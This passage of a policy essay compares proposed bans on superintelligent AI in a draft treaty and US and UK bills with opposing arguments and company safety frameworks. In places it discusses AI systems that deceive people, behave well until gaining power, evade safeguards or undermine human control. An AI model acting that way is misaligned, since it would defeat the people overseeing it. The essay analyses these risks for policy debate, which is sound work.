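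This helps explain why the draft would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, even if the work needed very little computing power. That is arguably a bigger intrusion than the limit on training, because it restricts what people may investigate and publish rather than what they do with scarce machines. Banned research would also be hard to separate from ordinary research, since an algorithm that makes a chatbot cheaper to train also makes a more capable one affordable.

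The treaty would bind states, so fines and prison terms for individuals would depend on each country's own laws. It would limit new training and research but let people keep using today's models. The treaty is still a draft written by researchers, and no government backs it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced a proposal to ban superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose banning superintelligence outright. On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493).

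The Sanders bill defines superintelligence in two ways, as a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks and as a system that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). The second definition comes closer to naming extinction than anything in the other three proposals. It is also the hardest to test, because a prosecutor would have to show that a system could destroy or disempower humanity without observing it do so.

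The definition in the Sanders bill seems to have changed during drafting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the bill, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. An Associated Press report published by Fortune, *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes the introduced bill as covering systems that exceed human ability.

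Dropping "match" narrows the definition considerably. On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the earlier wording would have outlawed Astra as a superintelligence, while the later wording would do so only if Astra also beat people at most tasks.

A separate clause prohibits systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. They include the ability to:

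- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The first two come from Del Schlangen's article in the libertarian magazine Reason, and the other three from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Any one of the six is enough. Schlangen reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use.

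The bill also pauses work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, while the ban on superintelligence has no end date. After the pause, Stan reports, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

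People who violate the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Others who worry about superintelligence have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

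The bill's prospects are poor. Republicans control Congress, and the week the bill was introduced, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the United Kingdom

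The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the text with a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

The proposed UK ban covers a system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's draft, *UK ASI Security Bill*, lists those authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare the system's abilities with those of humans.

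This definition sets a capability threshold based on loss of control, and has the advantage of describing what people fear. A system that could defeat an army and a government could plausibly disempower a population, whatever its score on a reasoning test. The definition also covers a perfectly obedient system, because it depends on the system's capabilities rather than its goals.

Under the British definition, whether a system is illegal depends partly on how strong the British state is. The same software could become legal if the police and the armed forces improved their cyber defences. The definition might also include machines that nobody would call superintelligent. A program that steers a huge swarm of armed drones could perhaps neutralise part of an army while being useless at law or chemistry. As with the second American definition, somebody would have to establish that a system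 has the prohibited ability without a real demonstration.

The bill would prohibit developing, deploying and operating these systems. It would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a global ban. ControlAI describes no condition under which the domestic ban would lapse, so ending it would presumably take another Act of Parliament.

Like the American bill, the draft restricts precursors, but of a different kind. Its "precursor resources", such as computing power, can be measured by quantity, capacity or throughput. A company can count its chips before it buys them, but it may learn only after training that a model can deceive people.

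Sobel told Parliament that a superintelligence on British soil would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel recommends a legal "kill switch" for dangerous AI but concedes its limits, since superintelligent systems would be more capable than the engineers and security services trying to contain them.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November 2026. Pinsent Masons points out that bills of this kind very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

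### Four systems under the four designs

To show how the designs differ, the table applies each one to a narrow scientific model, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), a leading commercial agent and a future system that surpasses all humans.

| System | RT0–RT4 tiers | Draft treaty | US bill | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-folding model | Legal after safety audits (RT1) | Legal below 10^24 FLOP | Probably legal | Legal |
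| Current open-weight model | RT2, or RT3 if it acts autonomously | Existing copies legal; new training above 10^24 FLOP banned | Banned if it has one precursor trait; new work paused from 10^25 FLOP | Probably legal |
| Current frontier agent | Deployment banned in effect (RT3); fully banned above 10^27 FLOP | Existing copies legal; new training banned | Probably banned | Unclear |
| System that surpasses all humans | Deployment banned in effect (RT3), or fully banned (RT4) | Banned by the compute limit or the research rules | Banned | Banned |

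AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, is better than any human at its one task. The Future of Life Institute gives it as an example of RT1 because it is neither autonomous nor general. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the 2021 version took about 3 × 10^21 operations to train, which is below even the treaty's monitoring line. A much larger protein model could exceed the treaty's limit and need an exemption, because the limit counts operations regardless of a model's purpose. Predicting protein shapes matches none of the American bill's five traits, but a related model that designs new proteins might help someone make a toxin.

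Meta reported that training its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A new model trained with that many operations would exceed the treaty's limit and fall under the American pause, but it would use only about a twenty-sixth of the computation needed for RT4.

Open weights cause further problems under two of the designs. An open-weight model that can work autonomously falls into RT3, which requires a kill switch that nobody can remove. Its developer could hardly meet that condition, because anyone who has the weights can edit them. The American bill prohibits possession as well as development, so if a downloaded model had a precursor trait, a university or hobbyist with a copy could be breaking the law along with the company that trained it.

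The frontier agent has all three of the Future of Life Institute's properties, because it is general, performs at expert level on many tasks, and can complete long pieces of work with little supervision. The institute presented its proposal as ordinary safety standards, like those for cars or medicines, but it would keep today's leading agents off the market until somebody proved them controllable. When the institute wrote the proposal in early 2025, it placed OpenAI's o3 model in RT2. The tiers have become stricter in practice as AI has improved.

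It is harder to tell whether any of these agents belongs in RT4, because companies seldom publish how much computation they used for their latest models. Outsiders therefore can't reliably list the models above 10^27 FLOP. A government could enforce the cap only if it first made developers disclose how much computation they used.

The British definition is the hardest to apply to the same agent. An agent that can break into computers might help criminals to "circumvent" the police, and an attack on hospitals or the power grid could seriously damage national security. A court might decide that this meets the definition, or that Parliament meant a system able to defeat the authorities in general rather than one that sometimes evades them.

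Both bills apply to a future superintelligence whatever methods its developers use. Proposals based on compute thresholds are less certain to stop one. If developers found a way to train a superintelligence with fewer than 10^24 operations, the treaty would restrict it only through its research rules, and the Future of Life Institute's tiers would allow them to build it under an approved plan.

### Whether the American bill outlaws existing AI

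Schlangen argues in a November 2026 article in Reason that the American bill would criminalise today's AI for what later systems might do. The main evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of prohibited traits, and a system with either one would be banned.

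The research trait is open to interpretation. A defence lawyer could argue that automating AI research means doing the whole job without people, and that current models do only parts of it, but the bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research. Schlangen cites an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether that counts as a great acceleration.

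The objection is much harder to answer for the hacking trait. If models already get around restrictions to break into computers, as the sponsors say in their press release, then they have a prohibited trait now. The press release doesn't bind a court, but critics can fairly rely on it. The objection succeeds on this point, and the bill as drafted appears to outlaw AI that already exists.

Roll Call reports that Sanders, one of the sponsors, thinks it is irresponsible to let company leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control. A ban on finished superintelligence alone would therefore come too late, because by then it might be impossible to enforce. Criminal law already forbids some steps towards a harm, such as possessing the materials for a bomb. MIRI applies the same reasoning when it sets its compute limit far below the scale of today's leading models.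 Anyone who accepts the case for an outright ban probably has to accept a ban on some precursors too.

That reasoning supports only some of the traits on the list. Automated AI research is a direct route to more capable AI, and a system's ability to modify its own functions could be another. Helping to design a biological weapon is a grave danger but not a step towards superintelligence, and the earlier argument for rules on access and safeguards applies to it. Deception is an even broader trait, since almost any fluent chatbot can deceive someone if a user asks it to play a bluffing game.

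The precursor ban covers more than the pause does. The pause starts at 10^25 operations and ends when the new department has its rules. The precursor ban, as Schlangen describes it, applies to a system of any size and extends to people who merely possess or fund one. The sponsors might answer that they intend the bill to stop work on frontier models, but that explains only the pause. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Both statements would be easier to believe if the precursor clause applied only above some minimum scale or ability.

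Vague wording is a more serious problem here because the penalty is prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Deciding whether a system "could lead to" superintelligence requires a forecast on which experts disagree, and a developer whose forecast was wrong could be accused of recklessness.

Better drafting could fix much of this while still covering precursors. Congress could replace "the capacity to deceive" with a specified result on a specified test, or regulate measurable resources as the British draft does. It could let the department order a developer to remove a dangerous ability before anyone faces prosecution. Sanders and Casar already want the department to supervise such removals. Congress could also exempt existing models, as its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons exempted guns that people already owned. But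 that would leave models with hacking abilities in circulation, and software spreads much more easily than rifles.

Casar's skinny bill would avoid the weakest items on the list by covering only recursive self-improvement, but it would still need to define the term. Schlangen points out that the present bill uses it once without defining it, and AI companies already use their own models to help build the next ones. The new bill would have to specify how much of that help is allowed.

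## The case for keeping the top tier nearly empty

Many people who oppose a ban on superintelligence still want governments to regulate AI. They would reserve the prohibition tier for a short list of plainly harmful uses, impose duties on developers of powerful models, and make society more resilient. Some of them doubt that anyone can build superintelligence, but much of their case doesn't depend on that doubt.

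### Bans on specific uses

A ban works best when it is clear what it forbids and whom it protects. The practices forbidden by Article 5 of the EU's AI Act mostly fit that description. An employer who scans workers' faces for signs of anger knows what the software is for, the workers can complain, and a court can examine what happened. The employer can still use AI for other purposes. A ban on superintelligence would forbid a level of ability rather than a use, and courts would have no past cases to go by.

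Supporters of a ban can answer that laws often prohibit dangerous conduct before anyone gets hurt. Drink-driving laws, for example, punish drivers who hit nobody. But legislators passed those laws after many crashes, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence, so the answer works only if reasoning about a danger can substitute for a record of it.

The European Commission relied heavily on incident records in its first review of the AI Act's list of banned practices, which it finished in May 2026. Article 112 of the Act requires such a review every year. The Commission considers a new ban only if a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, Article 5 doesn't cover it, and other EU law leaves a gap. To find candidates, it consulted member states and the public and went through 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had collected between January 2024 and May 2025.

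Almost half of the incidents fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. The Commission also set aside "hypothetical" incidents, in which nobody had yet come to harm. It looked closely at about 30% of the total, two thirds of them for their relevance to Article 5. It singled out one gap in the law, which was its failure to ban software that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The EU has since banned such software. The Commission flagged a few other practices for monitoring, including AI-assisted scams and addictive design.

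Most member states that took part saw no need to change the list of bans, mainly because the bans were only a few months old and nobody had enforced them yet. One suggested banning AI intended to develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought existing law probably covered it. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 respondents to the public consultation proposed new bans. The Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the low figure is weak evidence of satisfaction.

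The Commission's report does not mention loss of control. That omission was likely because the review set aside harms that haven't happened, which excludes extinction, so it is weak evidence that European regulators see no need to prohibit superintelligence. The legal criteria are less of an obstacle to a ban, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to life, but the Commission would also have to find that the existing duties on powerful models were not enough.

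### AI as normal technology

Waiting for a record of harm is reasonable if a technology spreads slowly enough for people to respond. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in April 2025 that AI spreads this slowly. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a successor to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they think familiar patterns apply to it, including the long delay between inventing something and reorganising work around it. They explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they don't mean its effects will be mundane or predictable.

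Narayanan and Kapoor first answer the fear of misalignment by arguing that nobody gives a system important decisions until it has done well at smaller ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owner will shut it down long before it runs a factory. A system might instead behave well only until it has power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception, and safeguards outside the system, such as financial controls, add further protection.

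Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help to show whether it is. They liken it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee, however carefully they measure.

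The comparison with asteroid YR4 supports gathering more evidence before acting. But astronomers could watch YR4 without bringing it closer, while AI researchers learn about more capable systems largely by building them, so gathering the evidence that would settle the question may itself be dangerous. The argument from adoption has a similar limit, because customers' tests on small tasks offer less protection against a system that becomes dangerous in the laboratory, before any customer has tried it.

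*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because if AI is abnormal, it is more important for the West to keep building its defences and stay in charge of AI's direction. Doubting the "normal technology" view therefore doesn't automatically mean supporting a ban. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) argues more modestly that the idea of superintelligence shouldn't be dismissed, since AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously.

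### The least restrictive measure that works

Proportionality is the legal principle that a government should restrict people no more than its aim requires. European courts ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would do as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden. If testing, security rules and incident reports could keep a powerful model safe, a ban on it would be disproportionate.

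Narayanan and Kapoor made a version of this argument in 2026, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), Thompson asks whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Thompson agrees with them about AI's slow effect on jobs but thinks its dangers could justify "extraordinary" rules, such as barring companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lists three things that make an intervention extraordinary:

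- It restricts activity because of harms people expect, not harms that have occurred.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible, such as a toolmaker whose customers include criminals.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order.

The more items on Narayanan and Kapoor's list apply to a measure, the stronger its justification has to be, especially if a milder measure is available. By this standard, a ban on superintelligence is less extraordinary than it sounds. It is precautionary, but an Act of Congress or Parliament is normal lawmaking, and the developer of a misaligned system that killed people would be directly responsible for the deaths, with no criminal in between. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and their list counts more heavily against rules meant to keep models away from hackers and terrorists than against this ban.

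Their 2025 essay raises a deeper objection. They argue that a core principle of liberal democracy is that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many reasonable people reject the belief that superintelligence would kill everyone. But a company that builds superintelligence also exposes everyone to the consequences of a controversial belief, that it can control the system. Some people will have to live with the consequences of a belief they reject whether or not the law changes, so the principle can settle the matter only if it is worse for a government to impose a restriction than for a company to impose a risk.

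Supporters of a ban can also accept proportionality and still win the argument. Proportionality requires the least restrictive measure that works, and they hold that nothing milder than a ban would work, because nobody knows what safety conditions to put in a licence. The dispute is then about whether the alternatives would work.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor instead favour resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep functioning. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which uses export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models to try to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

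Narayanan and Kapoor first object that nonproliferation is very hard to enforce. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such bottleneck for AI. In 2026 they put the gap between the most capable models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. A government trying to preserve that gap would have to restrict open-weight models and then access to commercial ones. They challenge supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop.

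They also think nonproliferation makes society fragile. If a few companies supply every model, many products share the same flaws, as Windows computers did when worms spread through them in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the access that safety work requires. And if somebody stole a model's weights, a country that had relied on keeping them secret would have few other defences.

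Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of resilience is cybersecurity. When worms and viruses began to cause billions of dollars in damage, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, automated their testing and got better at issuing patches. Automated tools have for years been better than unaided people at finding flaws, and these tools remained freely available because defenders could use them too. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

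They concede that the early years of internet security were painful, that AI may again give attackers the advantage for a time, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to legislate, spend and coordinate, which the US federal government does badly.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation doesn't apply to an outright ban. A ban on building superintelligence leaves no privileged group of companies in possession of it, which mostly removes the worry about concentration. The enforcement problem remains. Advocates of a treaty reply that advanced chips are a physical bottleneck, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect falling training costs to make monitoring data centres impractical.

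Resilience also has a limit, because humanity can recover only if some people survive. Some of the measures prevent harm as well as repair it. DNA screening would obstruct a misaligned AI that needed a pathogen, just as it would obstruct a terrorist. But it would have to work against an adversary much more capable than any terrorist, and a single failure could lead to extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that the two aims can conflict. They sort resilience policies into four groups and expect three to help however AI develops. Those three include protecting the free press, funding research on AI risks, building early-warning systems and shielding whistleblowers. They accept that the fourth group, which promotes competition, open models and a variety of regulators, might make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would still pursue it cautiously while preparing to change course.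 They doubt that compromise between the two camps will work. Even so, nothing in the other three groups conflicts with a ban, so a government could adopt most of their programme and also prohibit superintelligence.

### Limits on control and knowledge

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026), a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, proposes regulating what AI systems can access instead of how intelligent they are. He breaks a system's power to affect the world into intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C), which covers the actions a system can take with its permissions, tools and physical access. He scores each from 0 to 1 and combines them as IKC + KC + C. Intelligence appears only in the first term, where knowledge and control multiply it, so a highly intelligent system that can't act on anything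 has no effect. Control can do harm without the other two, as when a ruler of ordinary ability inherits a police state.

To estimate how much intelligence speeds up discovery, Luuk simulated agents that test ideas. A share *r* of the available ideas is productive. An agent with intelligence β picks the best idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of choosing a productive one is:

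β + (1 − β)*r*

Suppose one idea in ten is productive. An agent with intelligence β = 0.9 picks a productive idea 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 only 19% of the time, so the more intelligent agent is about 4.8 times as fast. As productive ideas become rarer, this advantage approaches nine, the ratio of the two intelligence levels, but never exceeds it.

The cleverer of these two agents had a simulated advantage of 1.8 to 8.9 times. In a digital setting, adding ten steps that needed authorisation cut the advantage from 8.6 to 2.8, because the cleverer agent wasted little time elsewhere and so lost proportionately more to waiting. Slow experiments also limited how quickly an agent could finish. Even an agent that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in a physical setting where each test took a hundred times as long, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

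The ceiling of nine comes from the intelligence levels Luuk assigned to the two agents. With a gap of a thousand to one, the advantage reached 82 times. The simulated agents also choose one idea at a time, whereas a real system could run many experiments at once. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration, and it gives much better support for the general point that physical experiments take time than for any particular number.

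Luuk makes an exception for purely digital systems, where tests run at computer speed and an AI could gain access and use it before anyone reacted. For these, Luuk proposes requiring physical keys and approval by several people for critical actions. Luuk also grants that if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence could find and exploit, control would be futile and alignment would be the only protection. Luuk thinks whether a system has such a flaw depends on how people build it, while MIRI's researchers expect a superintelligence to find a way through.

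Luuk argues against limiting intelligence on the grounds that if an AI improves itself quickly, no operator could reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, limits on control have time to work. This is a good argument against restraining a system that is already running, but it doesn't answer a ban, which is meant to stop anyone from creating the system. Luuk's stronger point is that a limit on intelligence does nothing about a mediocre system with too much access. A government could reasonably want both kinds of limit.

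Luuk cites a 2025 paper by Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça on superintelligence and "charismatic extinction threats". The phrase recalls the charismatic animals in conservation campaigns, such as pandas, which attract more donations than endangered beetles. By analogy, a threat that would make a good film may get more attention from legislators than it deserves. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar concern about priorities, since they think inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more if AI is a normal technology. But a danger's appeal is not evidence against it. Astronomers are right to look for dangerous asteroids even though asteroid impacts have inspired several films.

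### The cost to useful systems

A ban also does harm if it takes away AI that would benefit people. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, raised this objection on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), Castro called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" and argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families.

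Castro's statement came almost three weeks before the bill, and it describes the plan as broader than its sponsors do. The sponsors wanted to prohibit superintelligence permanently and only pause other advanced work. Sanders made the case for this to the Associated Press by asking whether people really want an AI that could act independently of human control once it was smarter than they are (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, accepts that superintelligence could go "extremely right" but doesn't think anyone should take the gamble. Someone who considers extinction likely enough won't think a large possible gain makes up for it, so pointing to the benefits doesn't answer his position.

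A ban could easily extend to useful systems. The bill's list of forbidden traits seems to cover AI already in use, as Schlangen objected in *Reason*.

This kind of overreach has precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that encryption later became the foundation of online banking and shopping.

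Congress narrowed the bomb-making bill before passing it, so that it applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. The encryption rules, by contrast, went into force, and undoing them took court rulings and executive action. A broad draft is therefore a good reason to narrow the definition before a ban on superintelligence takes effect, but not a reason to reject every such ban. Even with a narrower definition, a ban would do some harm, because it has to cover precursors that can be useful in themselves.

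### How many systems the strict tiers hold

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk under its planned law. Researchers have tested this estimate on several German samples, which also give an idea of how many systems a prohibition tier would cover.

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 106 systems under drafts of the law. The systems came from a public library of business uses, such as marketing, purchasing and recruitment. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk and could not decide on 40%, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. One system, in IT and security, was possibly prohibited. Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, classified German AI products and projects listed on a public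 platform and found that the 2021 draft would regulate about 30% of them. They warned that the list was not representative.

The largest study since the Act became law is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026). It covers 628 German start-ups with 2,451 uses of AI between them. The researchers had a language model collect descriptions from the web, and five other models voted on the risk level of each use. Two people then reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 of the companies. Of the remaining 559:

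- 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use
- 147 (26.3%) had only transparency duties
- 270 (48.3%) were low-risk
- none had a prohibited use

The language models put 197 companies in the high-risk group, and human reviewers moved 55 of them down. The reviewers saw the models' answers before deciding, so the two judgements were not independent.

The appliedAI Institute concludes that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German start-ups. It may be right, but the two figures measure different things. The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute classified each company by its riskiest use. Companies had about four uses each, and one high-risk use was enough to put a company in the high-risk group, so the share of high-risk applications could be well below 25%.

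The studies found no prohibited uses, but they may have missed some, because the researchers worked from public descriptions and few companies would advertise an illegal product. Start-ups may also have dropped plans for such products because of the law, in which case the empty tier would be a sign that the law worked. The studies still support the view that Article 5 forbids very little of what ordinary AI businesses do.

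### Rare systems and systems that do not yet exist

A prohibition tier can be nearly empty because few businesses want to sell what it bans, as with social scoring under Article 5 of the EU AI Act. It can also be empty because nobody has yet built a system with the capability it describes, as would be the case with a tier for superintelligence.

The German counts measure only how many existing products qualify, not how near anyone is to superintelligence or how dangerous it would be. The researchers sorted the products by use, so if one of the 628 start-ups had been close to building a superintelligence for office work, they would have recorded its product as an office tool. The sample also left out the American and Chinese companies with the most advanced models.

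A tier can be important even if it has few members. Only two laboratories in the world are authorised to hold the smallpox virus, and the rules that keep it out of all the others are among the most valuable in public health. A tier that only ever applied to one AI system could matter more than all the other tiers combined if that system were able to kill everyone. The low counts also help to show that a prohibition tier need not burden a large part of the industry, as long as it is defined narrowly.

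Another argument from critics is that superintelligence doesn't exist. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply in Persuasion to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty, has the subtitle "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence.

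The subtitle is wrong as a general rule about law. The United Kingdom banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, although nobody had cloned a person. A cloned baby is much easier to define than a superintelligence, but that is a reason to avoid poor definitions, not a reason to wait. Newport's claim is more serious, though it doesn't show that a ban would do harm. If nobody can build superintelligence, a law that forbids only superintelligence prevents nothing and does very little harm. The harm comes from the compute limits and lists of precursor traits, so this objection rests mostly on the worry about useful systems.

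Narayanan has since suggested regulating full recursive self-improvement, a still-hypothetical closed loop with no people in it. In a September 2026 post about an Anthropic chart of how far AI has automated the company's work, Narayanan noted that the highest level of automation still stood at zero. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and thinks this helps them stay in control. A closed loop could end that, and Narayanan considers it arguably a much more important and practical target for regulation than superintelligence, compute thresholds or harm thresholds.

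Narayanan did not call for a ban, and still doubts that such a loop would necessarily lead to superintelligence. But an inspector could more easily check whether people take part in a company's research than whether a model is smarter than everyone. The proposal is also similar to Casar's planned "skinny bill".

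## The case for a ban triggered by measured danger

A conditional ban stops a developer only once tests show a stated danger. Its supporters want a prohibition tier that can stop a company, but they would require evidence from actual systems before placing a model in it, and would not consider an argument about future systems enough.

AI companies tried this idea in voluntary safety policies before any government did, so it has a short track record. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but the policy did not require it to stop.

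### How an if-then commitment works

A third-party summary of the February 2026 rewrite, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), calls these rules "conditional, or if-then, commitments". In full, such a commitment has four steps:

1. The developer describes a dangerous ability before any model has it, such as helping someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models for that ability as they improve.
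3. It names the safeguards that a model with the ability would need.
4. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer stops releasing it, or stops training more capable ones.

The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* worked roughly this way. Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

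The main advantage of a conditional ban over an outright one is that people don't have to agree on how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can support the same rule, because they disagree only about how soon it will take effect. Until then, people keep the benefits of better AI. A conditional ban also does well on proportionality, since it restricts nobody until a test detects danger.

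The attraction of an if-then rule over a nearly empty tier is that it settles the government's response before any company has a product to lose. A government that waits for harm has to work out its response during a crisis, while companies lobby to protect products they already sell.

All this depends on the fourth step, the halt. Without it, an if-then commitment is a plan for extra precautions, much like the duties the EU places on providers of the most powerful models. It also leaves in place the burden of proof that Miotti objected to, because development stays legal until a test reveals a problem.

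### The top levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

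That is a real prohibition tier, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI sets no Critical level for loss of control as such, because it lists abilities like undermining safeguards as research topics without thresholds. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High for hacking. It had not placed any model at Critical.

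Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the highest level for AI research if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. The framework also has exploratory levels for loss of control, which cover models with enough situational awareness and stealth that the company can't rule out their undermining human control. Google DeepMind requires a safety case that its own governance body accepts before it releases a model at one of the research levels or uses it widely inside the company. This restricts use more than development. In November 2025 the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its critical levels.

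### Anthropic's threshold and its missing halt

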